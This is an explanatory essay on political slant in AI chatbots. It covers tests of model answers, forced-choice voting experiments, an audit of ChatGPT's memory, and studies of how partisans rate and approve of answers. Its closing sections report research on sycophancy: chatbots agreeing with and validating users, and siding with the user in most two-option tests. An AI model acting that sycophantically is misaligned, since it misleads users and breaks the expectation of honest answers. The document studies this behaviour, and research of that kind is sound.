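| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

A single number for slant can't distinguish a model that gives both sides from one that takes different sides on different questions. Subtracting the right-only answers from the left-only ones gives both Grok and Gemini a score of 7 points. But Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while Grok took one side in almost three quarters of its answers, sometimes the left and sometimes the right. On trans rights, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments.

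The models had to answer in 30 words or fewer, which leaves little room for two arguments, so the test partly measures which side a model leaves out when it lacks room for both. The rerun on LessWrong supports this reading, since left-only answers became less common without the limit. An Anthropic spokesperson also objected that Claude usually has more room for context, and OpenAI said that it could not replicate the findings. But the word limit can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini usually included both sides under the same limit.

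Gemini's result is also surprising because Google's models came last in Rozado's ranking. Google may have changed its model in the two years between, or the methods may measure different things. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Making a model pick a candidate

In October 2026 a research group called Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. The prompt named only the race, asked for one candidate and told the model not to hedge or just list both sides. The models could search the web and answered three times per race. Grok picked Republicans in 92% of the races and OpenAI's model picked Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK (*Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, 2026).

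These percentages leave out the refusals. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, checked Convovo's published data and found that GPT refused 313 times in 1,437 answers and Grok 375 times. GPT named a major-party candidate in 1,111 answers, and 1,082 of these were Democrats. Grok named a major-party candidate in 1,038 answers, and 952 of these were Republicans. GPT therefore recommended a Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok recommended a Republican in 66%.

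Even so, these are lopsided results, but a forced choice measures how steady a preference is better than how strong it is. Suppose that a model has a constant lean toward one party, and that its preference also varies from answer to answer along a bell curve. Then

Share for the favoured party = Φ(lean / variation)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A share of 97% requires a lean about 1.9 times as large as the variation, and 92% requires one about 1.4 times as large. If the variation is tiny, the lean can be tiny too, and the model will still pick the same party nearly every time.

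Some of the lean may also come from the web. IBTimes UK reports that Grok often cited conservative sources, while the OpenAI model relied on Wikipedia and on outlets with OpenAI content partnerships. Convovo also ran a version with search turned off and the candidates' names and parties in the prompt. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once, it's hard to say which one made Grok refuse.

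OpenAI objects that Convovo used the API, the interface through which developers send prompts to a model, and that this doesn't show what people see in ChatGPT. Convovo's own checks support this, since the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to answer the same question. The test is therefore poor evidence of what ordinary ChatGPT users see. The API doesn't show the model alone either, because each request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens of text that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't read. The test still matters for products that other companies build on the API, and OpenAI's objection doesn't explain why two models given the same prompt chose opposite parties.

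Ordinary users also tell a chatbot what they want. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for strategic advice on stopping Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate for mayor. Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. That advice followed from the voter's goal, so it is weak evidence of which way Claude leans.

### What ChatGPT tells its own users

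For Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension in the last days before the midterms. The extension sent the same political questions through each user's own account. ChatGPT answered each question twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model then rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on.

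ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, so the researchers used the gap between two memory-off answers as a baseline. The gap between a memory-on and a memory-off answer was 0.12 standard deviations larger, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. The difference seems to lie in what the answers emphasised, because the researchers found no substantial change in sources or tone. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

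These figures are preliminary, and turning memory off doesn't make a user anonymous, since the model often still receives a name and a rough location. The questions also pressed less for a direct answer than Convovo's did. One said the cost of living was the user's main concern and asked whom to support for the Senate in Texas, but didn't tell the model to stop hedging. The difference from Convovo's 97% therefore reflects how the questions were worded as well as how the products behave.

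For research on projection, the audit means that a Republican and a Democrat who each find ChatGPT's answers close to their own views may both be slightly right, because they get different answers. But the effect is small. If memory shifts the answers by the same amount for both parties, it separates them by less than 0.2 points on a scale from −3 to +3. A large disagreement about ChatGPT's politics would need some other explanation.

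### Must a harmless and honest model lean left?

Hagendorff argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must end up on the left, and that researchers who call this a bias are in effect arguing against alignment. Developers train models to avoid harm, which in practice means avoiding content such as hate speech and exclusionary language. Liberals emphasise harm and fairness, while conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines don't mention. Developers also train models to be truthful, which in science and medicine usually means following expert consensus. People on the far right reject that consensus more often on climate change and vaccines. Hagendorff also cites research in which pushing models to be more truthful on factual questions made them lean further left.

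As Neuman observed, a model can seem biased just because it rejects a falsehood, and The Decoder criticises the Washington Post's scoring on similar grounds. But much of the slant in the Post's test concerned matters that facts can't settle. GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care, all of which an honest person could support or oppose.

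A rule to avoid harm doesn't settle political disputes until someone decides what counts as harm. Opponents of abortion believe that it kills a person, and supporters of long prison sentences worry about future victims, so both are making arguments about harm. Developers give guidelines a political lean when they decide whose injuries count and how much. Hagendorff acknowledges that a "right-wing alignment" might emphasise community, authority and sacredness, and says that current discussions of alignment don't consider these values. The lean therefore results from the values developers chose to include, and they could have chosen others.

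The timing also fits poorly with Hagendorff's view that the bias appears to come from post-training, when developers train for harmlessness. Rozado found a mild left lean in base models on every measure except the quizzes, and Ceron and colleagues found that most models' stances matched their pre-training data before any post-training. This evidence is weak because base models write so incoherently, but it suggests that training for harmlessness increases an existing lean.

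Gemini 3.1 Pro is a difficult case for Hagendorff's claim that aligned models must lean left. Google trains it to be safe, yet it gave only left-leaning arguments in just 7% of its answers. Hagendorff could reply that giving harmful views equal weight is a failure of alignment, but that would make the claim true by definition, because any model that stopped leaning left would count as badly aligned.

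### Where is the middle?

The best-supported finding is that most mainstream chatbots lean left on American issues when they lean at all. Different teams found this using phrase counts, labelled policy proposals, quizzes and hand-sorted answers. Rozado's results also suggest that chatbots lean further left than the base models they are built on, although the quizzes may exaggerate the difference.

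The size of the slant is much less certain, because it depends heavily on the instructions the chatbot is given. Rankings of companies are not very reliable either. Grok, for example, is hard to rank because its versions have come out as moderately left, as an "establishment liberal", as nearly even between left and right, and as Republican in 92% of the choices that Convovo counted.

Each method also puts the political middle in a different place. Comparing a chatbot with Congress puts it halfway between the two parties' positions that year. A quiz puts it wherever the person who wrote the quiz chose. Public opinion can also serve as the middle. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support according to Gallup, so by that standard they were to the left of the public. Under a standard of equal space for both sides, they should have presented both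 cases regardless of the polls.

A chatbot that gives both sides equal space can still seem slanted. The Washington Post asked chatbots whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. The scoring treats that answer as balanced, but a reader who thinks conquest has no respectable defence would say that Gemini had moved to the right. Schaul notes that many scholars consider neutrality impossible, since a middle position is still a position and tends to benefit the stronger side. More testing can't resolve this, because choosing the midpoint requires deciding which views deserve to be included.

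Researchers can compare the slant of different answers without knowing exactly where the political centre is. Princeton's researchers could compare answers with memory on and off even if their AI judges misplaced the centre, as long as the judges made the same mistake both times. Similarly, if Republicans and Democrats score the same answer differently, their politics has probably affected the scores. It is harder to say which group misread the answer, except in extreme cases. For example, someone who thinks GPT-5.5's 30-word answers come from a right-wing chatbot is mistaken by any of these standards.

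## Do Republicans and Democrats see the same slant?

Republicans and Democrats mostly agree on which way chatbots lean, but Republicans see a stronger lean. The main evidence is a 2025 study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments of answers from 24 LLMs on 30 political topics. Participants didn't know which model had written each answer.

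The questions were blunt and offered two options. In *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, Shibu (2025) quotes one about whether the federal minimum wage should go up significantly or stay where it is. Others dealt with tariffs, defunding the police, birthright citizenship and whether Russia is an ally. The researchers also asked participants what else they would ask a chatbot, and added some of their suggestions.

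### From judgments to a score

Participants compared two answers at a time. Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then in which direction. Without the "both" and "neither" options, the comparison could only rank the answers, and the milder of two left-wing essays would look like the right-wing one.

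The total works out at exactly 18 judgments per person. In *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay about the project, Hall says that the researchers scored each model by averaging the judgments. The simplest way to do this is to count a lean toward Republicans as +1, a lean toward Democrats as −1 and no lean as 0:

Slant = (judgments of a Republican lean − judgments of a Democratic lean) / all judgments

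OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. If the researchers used this scale, 100 judgments of o3 would include 17 more for a Democratic lean than for a Republican one. There could be 17 judgments of a Democratic lean and 83 of no lean. There could also be 50 of a Democratic lean, 33 of a Republican lean and 17 of no lean, which would mean readers were much more divided. Both cases give the same average, so it shows little about how much readers agreed.

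### Results by company, topic and party

Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that readers saw the strongest left lean in OpenAI's models, followed by those of Elon Musk's xAI. Google's and DeepSeek's averages were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Fox Business reports that all the models leaned left. Both can be true, because an estimate can fall slightly to the left of zero without being reliably different from it. Harrison also says that OpenAI's slant was four times Google's, but that ratio is less precise than it sounds. Google's score is so close to zero that a small change in it would alter the ratio a lot.

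The difference between companies also shows up topic by topic. Readers saw a left lean in o3's answers on 27 of the 30 topics and no lean on the other three. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, they saw a left lean on six topics, a right lean on three and no lean on 21. If the 180,126 judgments were spread evenly, each model would have roughly 250 per topic. That is too few to tell a slight lean from none, so some topics counted as having no lean may have a small one.

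Ratings of answers about the death penalty show that readers were responding to the text and not just to the idea of an AI. Readers placed one answer, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on the left. It supported abolition because execution rules out a second chance, and it didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers rated an answer from Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning. If they had simply assumed that AI is left-wing, they would have placed all three on the left.

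Republicans saw a left lean at all eight companies in the study, and Democrats saw one at seven. The lean Republicans saw was stronger. The Democrats' result is more persuasive than the Republicans' result alone, because Democrats were reporting a bias that helps their own side.

### Newer models

All 24 models are now out of date. Google released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 and OpenAI released o3 in April, and both companies have replaced them several times since.

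Hall's essay describes a later round of ratings, covering the major models available by late summer 2025. Readers again saw a noticeable left lean in all of them except Gemini. Grok, previously near the top for left lean, now ranked first, despite Musk's complaints about "woke" AI. Republicans again saw more of a left lean than Democrats and independents did. Hall writes that even Democrats saw a left bias in almost all the models, but his breakdown by party shows that they saw one in only three of the five models it covers. The first study counted companies rather than individual models, so the drop from seven in eight to three in five may not mean that Democrats' views changed.

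The Washington Post didn't ask Republicans and Democrats to rate the answers in its test of newer models, so the test can't show whether the two groups would have agreed. Readers may no longer put Grok furthest left, since its lean has varied so much from one version to the next.

### Splitting perceived slant in two

Perceived slant (the lean that readers report) can be divided into a part the parties share and a part on which they differ:

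Shared part = (Republicans' rating + Democrats' rating) / 2

Partisan part = Democrats' rating − Republicans' rating

The table applies this to three answers. All the numbers in it are invented, and negative ratings mean a lean to the left.

| Invented answer | Republicans' rating | Democrats' rating | Shared part | Partisan part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
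| B | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.40 |
| C | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.40 |

Both parties think answer A leans left, but Republicans think it leans further left than Democrats do. Each party thinks answer B favours the other party, which is the hostile media effect. Each thinks answer C favours its own side, which is consistent with social projection. B and C have the same average rating, which hides the disagreement between the parties.

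The real results resemble answer A, but the direction of the ratings isn't enough to show that party matters little. Suppose Republicans rate an answer −0.30 and Democrats rate it −0.02 (invented numbers again). Both parties see a left lean, yet the partisan part is 0.28 and the shared part is only −0.16. Two ratings on the same side of zero show only that the shared part is at least half as large as the partisan part. If Republicans see a lean and Democrats see none, the partisan part is exactly twice the shared part. This may be roughly true of the two models in Hall's later round in which Democrats saw no left lean.

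The shared part may differ from the true slant, because both parties could be wrong in the same direction, for example if everyone has heard that chatbots are left-wing. The partisan part combines projection with any disagreement about where the middle is.

### Why didn't Democrats see a lean to the right?

Democrats saw a lean to the left at seven of the eight companies, although the hostile media effect predicts that they will see a lean to the right. In the study of news about the Beirut massacre, by contrast, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students put the same broadcast on opposite sides of the midpoint.

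But the hostile media effect concerns balanced coverage, and much of what these participants read wasn't balanced. An answer that gives only the case for abolishing the death penalty leans left by almost any standard, and a Democrat who read it accurately would see that too. Media researchers also recognise a weaker version, the relative hostile media effect, in which both sides see the same lean but the side it works against sees more of it. The Stanford ratings fit that version, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that people notice more quickly when arguments they would have made themselves are missing.

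Google's models come closer to a proper test because their answers were more balanced. Republicans still saw a left slant in them, but the average over all readers was near zero, so the other readers must have placed the answers further to the right than Republicans did. This counts as the full hostile media effect only if Democrats saw a right lean, and an average near zero is also consistent with Democrats seeing no lean.

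### Asking the models to be neutral

The researchers also told the models to answer neutrally and had people rate the new answers. Harrison reports that participants found the neutral answers less biased and of higher quality. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, according to the Polarization Research Lab.

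This result suggests that at least some of the party gap depends on what the answer contains. If Republicans marked down every AI text by a fixed amount, a more neutral answer would move both parties' ratings equally and leave the gap unchanged. If Republicans are instead reacting to left-leaning material, removing some of it should move their ratings further than Democrats' ratings and narrow the gap. In the invented example, Republicans' rating of answer A might go from −0.30 to −0.15 and Democrats' from −0.10 to −0.05, which would halve both the shared part and the partisan part.

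People also said they were more likely to trust the neutral answers and to consider using the model that wrote them, though Republicans' interest in using it rose only modestly. People may not do what they say in a survey, and nobody tracked whether the participants later used the model. Separate experiments test whether people rate answers highly because they agree with them.

The neutral answers' ratings may partly reflect their wording, since they contained more words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". A model could learn to use these words while making the same arguments as before, and readers who take such words as a sign of fairness might not notice. Researchers could test this by adding the words to a one-sided answer without changing its arguments.

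Models can write answers that people find more neutral, but they are poor at predicting which answers people will find slanted. Grimmer told Fox Business that models could not assess bias the way respondents did, and Hall says that model ratings often differ from those of real Americans. This matters for studies that use AI judges, such as Princeton CITP's audit of ChatGPT's memory. The judges in that audit may have measured a difference in the text that users wouldn't notice, or missed one that they would.

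### Facts that look like slant

One objection to the study builds on Neuman's point that a model can seem biased just because it is correct. If that happened here, a developer who adjusts a model to please readers who saw bias will make it less accurate.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall don't think this explains their results, because their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't resolve, and because Republicans, Democrats and independents all saw slant on many of them.

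The first reason is good but incomplete, because answers to questions about values can still contain factual claims. No fact can establish whether the state should execute murderers, but an answer may include the claim that executions don't deter crime or that they cost more than life imprisonment. Questions about the minimum wage and tariffs mix values and facts even more, because much of the public argument is over how these policies affect jobs and prices.

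Democrats saw the lean too, and they have no motive to dismiss facts that help them, so the result can't be explained simply by Republicans rejecting inconvenient facts. But a Democrat can recognise a statement as one that Democrats make without thinking it false or unfair. If an answer about energy policy began by saying that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, readers from both parties might mark it as leaning left because they know Democrats say so more often. They would then be agreeing about who usually says it, not about whether the answer is slanted. Participants were asked about bias, which should reduce this problem, but people don't always distinguish a biased statement from one they associate with a party.

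Hall accepts part of the objection. He told Harrison that what users find neutral may be incorrect, and that a chatbot that sounds like it is just stating the facts might seem biased for that reason alone. His essay also recalls a terrible answer that took no side. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini left it to the individual to decide.

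The researchers planned further work on questions where the facts are clear. In a good version, experts would first check every claim in the answers, and researchers would then compare accurate answers that happen to help the left with accurate ones that help the right. If Republicans saw slant only in the first group and Democrats only in the second, the objection would be largely correct. Until someone does this, the study supports a fairly confident conclusion about topics like the death penalty and a weaker one about topics like tariffs.

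### What people say when nobody shows them an answer

Pollsters usually ask about chatbots in general, without showing respondents any text. In April 2024, Rainie and Husser (2024, *AI & Politics '24*) asked 1,020 US adults whether AI systems' answers about politics are mostly fair to various groups or mostly biased against them. The share who were unsure was 63% for Republicans and 64% for Democrats.

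Among Republicans, 36% said the answers were biased against Republicans and 23% said they were biased against Democrats. Among Democrats the figures were 15% and 14%. Subtracting one from the other gives a rough net score on the same left-right scale as before:

Republicans: 23 − 36 = −13 points

Democrats: 14 − 15 = −1 point

The shared part is −7 points and the partisan part is 12 points. In this poll, unlike in answer A, the parties' disagreement was larger than the lean they agreed on. The arithmetic is crude, since the same person could say AI is biased against both parties. A one-point difference among a few hundred Democrats is also too small to be meaningful. Still, Democrats as a group didn't think chatbots lean right, so the full hostile media effect is missing here too.

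Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to say that AI is biased against Democrats, which suggests that some Republicans distrusted AI in general rather than only objecting to bias against their own side. People who had used LLMs were more likely to have an opinion and to say that the models are fair to every group.

People saw an answer in the anonymous ratings but not in the poll. The two were also a year apart, and the poll asked about bias against people's "views and experiences", which isn't quite the same as a lean toward a party. Still, it makes sense that party would matter more when people have no text to judge. Republicans and Democrats who have never asked a chatbot about politics have to rely on what others say about it, and they listen to different people.

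Most Americans may still be in that position. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) surveyed 5,273 adults in October 2026 and found that 8% were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, although about half of adults use chatbots for something. The figure depends a good deal on how pollsters ask, and Princeton CITP cites another survey that put the use of AI for election information at 40%. Many more people see political text written by AI without asking for it, since 65% of Americans report seeing AI summaries in search results at least sometimes.

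Republicans and Democrats report almost the same level of trust in chatbots for political information. Shin (2026), in *Where Americans get and trust political information*, analysed a survey of 2,954 Americans from October 2025 and found that about one in ten in each party trusted political information from chatbots most or nearly all of the time. For newspapers, television and radio, the figure was more than half among Democrats and about a quarter among Republicans. If a left-wing reputation had put Republicans off chatbots as it has put them off the news media, we would expect them to trust chatbots less than Democrats do. Trust may be too low overall for such a gap to show, because more than half of all respondents almost never trusted chatbots on politics. The parties could also distrust chatbots for different reasons, such as a perceived left lean among Republicans and dislike of technology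 billionaires among Democrats, which a single question about trust would not reveal.

Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* reports that in June 2025, 39% of 1,000 adults said generative AI comes with built-in assumptions and isn't neutral, 35% said it is neutral and everything depends on how people use it, and 26% were unsure. Far fewer people were undecided than in the 2024 poll, but the question never mentioned politics, so people who said AI isn't neutral could have had other kinds of assumptions in mind.

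### Outside the United States

Nearly all of this research concerns the two American parties, and its findings may not apply to countries with many parties or only one. The Danish team that gave models a candidate test, for example, measured the models' positions, not what Danish voters of different parties thought of them.

In China the relevant divide may be between countries. *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026), in *Science Communication*, describes an experiment on whether hostile media perceptions extend to chatbots. A chatbot corrects misinformation about climate change framed as a matter of rivalry between nations. Four groups get the correction from either a foreign or a Chinese AI, with or without its evidence, and a fifth serves as a control.

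If Chinese readers see more bias in a correction when it comes from a foreign AI, and the text is otherwise the same, the difference must come from the label or from their beliefs about foreign AI. Showing the evidence helps distinguish between kinds of distrust, because it should reassure a reader who only doubts the source's knowledge but may not reassure one who sees the source as an opponent. Corrections of false information also have an advantage over the American topics because they can be checked against the facts, so calling an accurate correction biased is a clearer mistake than calling an essay on the death penalty biased.

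The drawback is that Chinese readers are on only one side of the rivalry. They may have good reasons to be wary of a foreign chatbot on a subject that divides the two countries, as American readers may with a Chinese one. Giving the same corrections to readers in both countries would allow the split used above for Republicans and Democrats to be made by nationality.

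## Do people approve of AI answers because they agree with them?

Ratings of slant don't show what people want from a chatbot, because a reader who notices that an answer leans left may like that, dislike it or not care. Stray and colleagues asked about approval directly, in a study usually called PARETO after its dataset. People approved much more of answers they agreed with, but they approved almost as much of answers that gave both sides as of answers that gave only their own.

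### How the study worked

The researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans over values, from abortion and gun control to student debt, and for each chose one survey question that captured the main disagreement. They collected ten prompts per issue, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts. Some were neutral and others were loaded, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

Each of the 200 prompts had eight answers, for a total of 1,600. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side, after being told to state that side's arguments as facts and leave out disclaimers. It then condensed those two into a balanced answer. The limit was about 150 words.

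Each of the 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and read one randomly chosen AI answer on each, without knowing which model had written it or how the researchers had prompted it. They rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response", and wrote what they liked or disliked. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), so one step on the original five-point scale equals 0.25.

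The study grouped readers by their position on the issue, not by party. A Democrat who favours the death penalty, for example, counts as conservative on that issue. The study therefore measures the effect of agreeing with an answer. Party loyalty might have a different effect if the answer carried a party label.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side of the issue | Approval, liberal side of the issue |
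| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Four of the five default answers did better with readers on the liberal side. GPT's answer had the widest gap. Readers on the liberal side gave it 0.72, compared with 0.75 for an answer that argued only their case. Readers on the conservative side gave it 0.14 less than an answer that argued only their case.

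On average, liberals and conservatives approved of Grok's default answers at almost the same rate, but the answers did better with liberals on abortion and universal basic income and with conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Neither side liked them much overall. On school vouchers and hate speech, most of the models' default answers did better with the conservative side.

### What agreement adds and what balance costs

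The effect of agreement was the same size on both sides:

Conservative side: 0.74 − 0.47 = 0.27

Liberal side: 0.75 − 0.48 = 0.27

The same conservative answers scored 0.74 with one group and 0.48 with the other, a gap of slightly more than one step on the five-point scale. Because both groups rated the same answers, better writing can't explain the gap. The choice of model mattered less. The best and worst default answers were 0.05 apart among readers on the conservative side and 0.11 apart among those on the liberal side. But the models were all capable, and the study didn't deliberately include false or badly written answers, so it can't show whether agreement matters more than accuracy. Like most of the older experiments, it also can't separate motivated reasoning from sincere prior beliefs.

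Balance cost much less than disagreement did:

Conservative side: 0.74 − 0.68 = 0.06

Liberal side: 0.75 − 0.69 = 0.06

Balanced answers scored 0.68 or 0.69. If approval rose in proportion to the share of the text on the reader's side, they would have scored about 0.61, halfway between the opposing and agreeing answers. Approval rose by 0.21 from opposing answers to balanced ones, and by only another 0.06 from balanced answers to agreeing ones, which leave out the other side's case. Readers seem to care a lot about finding their own case in an answer and rather little about whether the other side's case is there too.

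The wording of the answers may exaggerate the differences in approval. The opposing answers stated contested arguments as plain facts, so some of their low scores may be a reaction to bluntness. The balanced answers opened by acknowledging several perspectives and closed with the trade-offs, which may have raised their approval scores.

These numbers also show when it would pay to tell people what they want to hear. Suppose that a chatbot guesses which side the user is on, is right with probability p, and gives a one-sided answer to match. Averaging the two sides of the table,

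Expected approval = 0.745p + 0.475(1 − p)

This exceeds the balanced answer's 0.685 only if p is above about 0.78. Knowing someone's party may not be enough to reach that, since most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions. But many users reveal their position in the question, so the chatbot hardly has to guess.

### Fair to whom?

Agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" was at most 2% lower, on average, for balanced answers than for answers that took the reader's side. A developer could take this as good news, since presenting both sides barely lowered partisans' ratings of fairness.

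The result is also strange, because an answer that gives both sides is fairer, in the ordinary sense, than one that argues a single side and presents it as fact. If readers had been judging even-handedness, the ratings should have gone up. Many of them were probably using "fair" to mean something like "reasonable", and people tend to find their own views reasonable.

The other ratings have the same problem, since they rose and fell with the fairness ratings. Stray and colleagues conclude that all seven measure a single thing, which they describe as ideologically motivated approval. Research on news has similarly found that readers' ratings of accuracy, fairness and objectivity reflect one general verdict. Some of the overlap may come from participants rating the answer on every statement in one sitting.

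The written comments raise similar doubts. When people liked a one-sided answer, 14% of their comments praised it as balanced and 26% praised its accuracy, with some comments doing both. For balanced answers that people liked, 13% of comments praised accuracy. Yet GPT-5.4 had made the balanced answers from the one-sided ones, so their claims were largely the same. A claim may seem more accurate when no opposing claim follows it, or when the text states it as fact. The percentages are approximate because a small OpenAI model sorted the comments without seeing the answers.

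### What readers disliked

Outright dislike was rare. The researchers counted an answer as disliked if its average rating across the seven statements was 0.25 or lower. 14% of one-sided answers, 7% of default answers and 4% of balanced ones met this threshold.

One-sidedness was the most common complaint about default answers. One reader objected that Claude "seems biased in calling the opposing view 'deeply difficult to defend'", a specific criticism that a person on either side could check. Others said an answer oversimplified the issue or ignored the asker's concerns. A few found it dehumanising to weigh a moral question in costs and benefits.

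Of the people who disliked a balanced answer, 45% still called it one-sided. This looks like the hostile media effect, and multiplying the two shares shows how often it occurred:

0.04 × 0.45 ≈ 0.018

In about one of every 55 readings, the reader strongly disliked the answer and called it one-sided. This figure leaves out milder complaints, and some of these readers may not have meant that the answer was biased against them in particular. Still, readers were rarely angry at an answer for being balanced. Only 10% of the people who disliked a balanced answer complained of false balance, while 20% found it unclear or incoherent, twice the share for disliked default answers. This may be partly because it is hard to fit two arguments, an opening and a conclusion into 150 words.

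Balance lowered approval much more on some issues than it did on average. Conservatives' approval on abortion was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side, and liberals' approval on cutting police funding was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute this to readers who disapproved of including the other side at all. That makes sense for abortion, since someone who believes it kills a person is unlikely to welcome a paragraph in its favour. It's also possible that the shortened paragraph left out the arguments these readers cared about most.

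Results for single issues are less certain than the averages. Each issue had only about 186 readings of a balanced answer for both sides combined, and among 40 combinations of issue and side, a few large drops would occur by chance. The abortion figure is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

### How far the results reach

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. They were mostly women, and their average age was 40. The researchers had to raise the payment to recruit enough conservatives. People who dislike technology companies or distrust universities may be missing from the sample.

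Participants also read a single answer to somebody else's question. A person who has just typed an angry question about immigration may have less patience with the other side than a participant who is paid three dollars to read it. The data show some sign of this, because even participants, who hadn't written the prompts, approved less of answers to loaded prompts than of answers to neutral ones.

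Every issue was about values. On a factual question, a balanced answer could devote a paragraph to a false claim, and high approval from both sides would then not be a good sign.

### Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them?

Conversations are a harder test of balance because the chatbot can respond to views the user has stated. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants consistently preferred chatbots that validated their views to chatbots that challenged them, and they chose to talk to the ones that agreed. They also thought the chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased and the ones that challenged them were highly biased.

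They were right to see bias in the disagreeable chatbots, which were meant to challenge them, but wrong to see none in a chatbot that kept taking their side. This is hard to reconcile with the ratings collected by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in which Democrats did notice a left lean. Perhaps people can spot a lean in their own favour when someone shows them two answers and asks about it, but don't look for one in a conversation that is going well.

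Those experiments offered a choice between two extremes, and most chatbots are neither. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also included an ordinary chatbot. They had 200 people in the US discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was told to be more sycophantic, and one was told to be less sycophantic. The fourth, which they called objective, was told to judge claims on their merits and to disagree respectfully when warranted.

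People liked the objective version least. On five-point scales, it scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the ordinary version scored 4.41 and 4.26. In separate tests, the objective version was much better at sticking to correct answers when a user pushed back, ending with 82% right against 60% for the ordinary one. People in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's survey asked for truthfulness more often than any other quality, but here the more truthful chatbot got worse ratings. Participants had no way of knowing it was more truthful, because their discussions were about opinions and did not include the accuracy tests.

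The sycophantic versions didn't do significantly better than the ordinary one, perhaps partly because it was already so agreeable. On three sets of two-option test questions, where 50% would be neutral, the ordinary version sided with the user 72% to 80% of the time.

Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked the objective version because it disagreed with them or because of its manner. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, separated the two in an experiment on personal conflicts. Participants read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong, written in either a warm, human-sounding style or a neutral, machine-like one. Agreement raised quality ratings, while warmth made almost no difference. Across the paper's experiments, people rated agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and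 they often called the AI "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their views.

Those experiments dealt with personal quarrels, not political disputes, and compared an agreeing AI with one that took the other side. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral option. After short conversations about personal matters with an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging AI, a small majority of the 500 participants (54.6%) wanted to continue with the agreeing one. They were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

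The main contrary evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, from investing money to supporting a public policy, and let them consult either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported what the user was already inclined to do, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales, and were slightly less keen to use it again.

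Those differences are tiny, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if people simply liked flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already agree with people about as much as people like. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and every one gave more arguments for the side the user leaned toward than against it.

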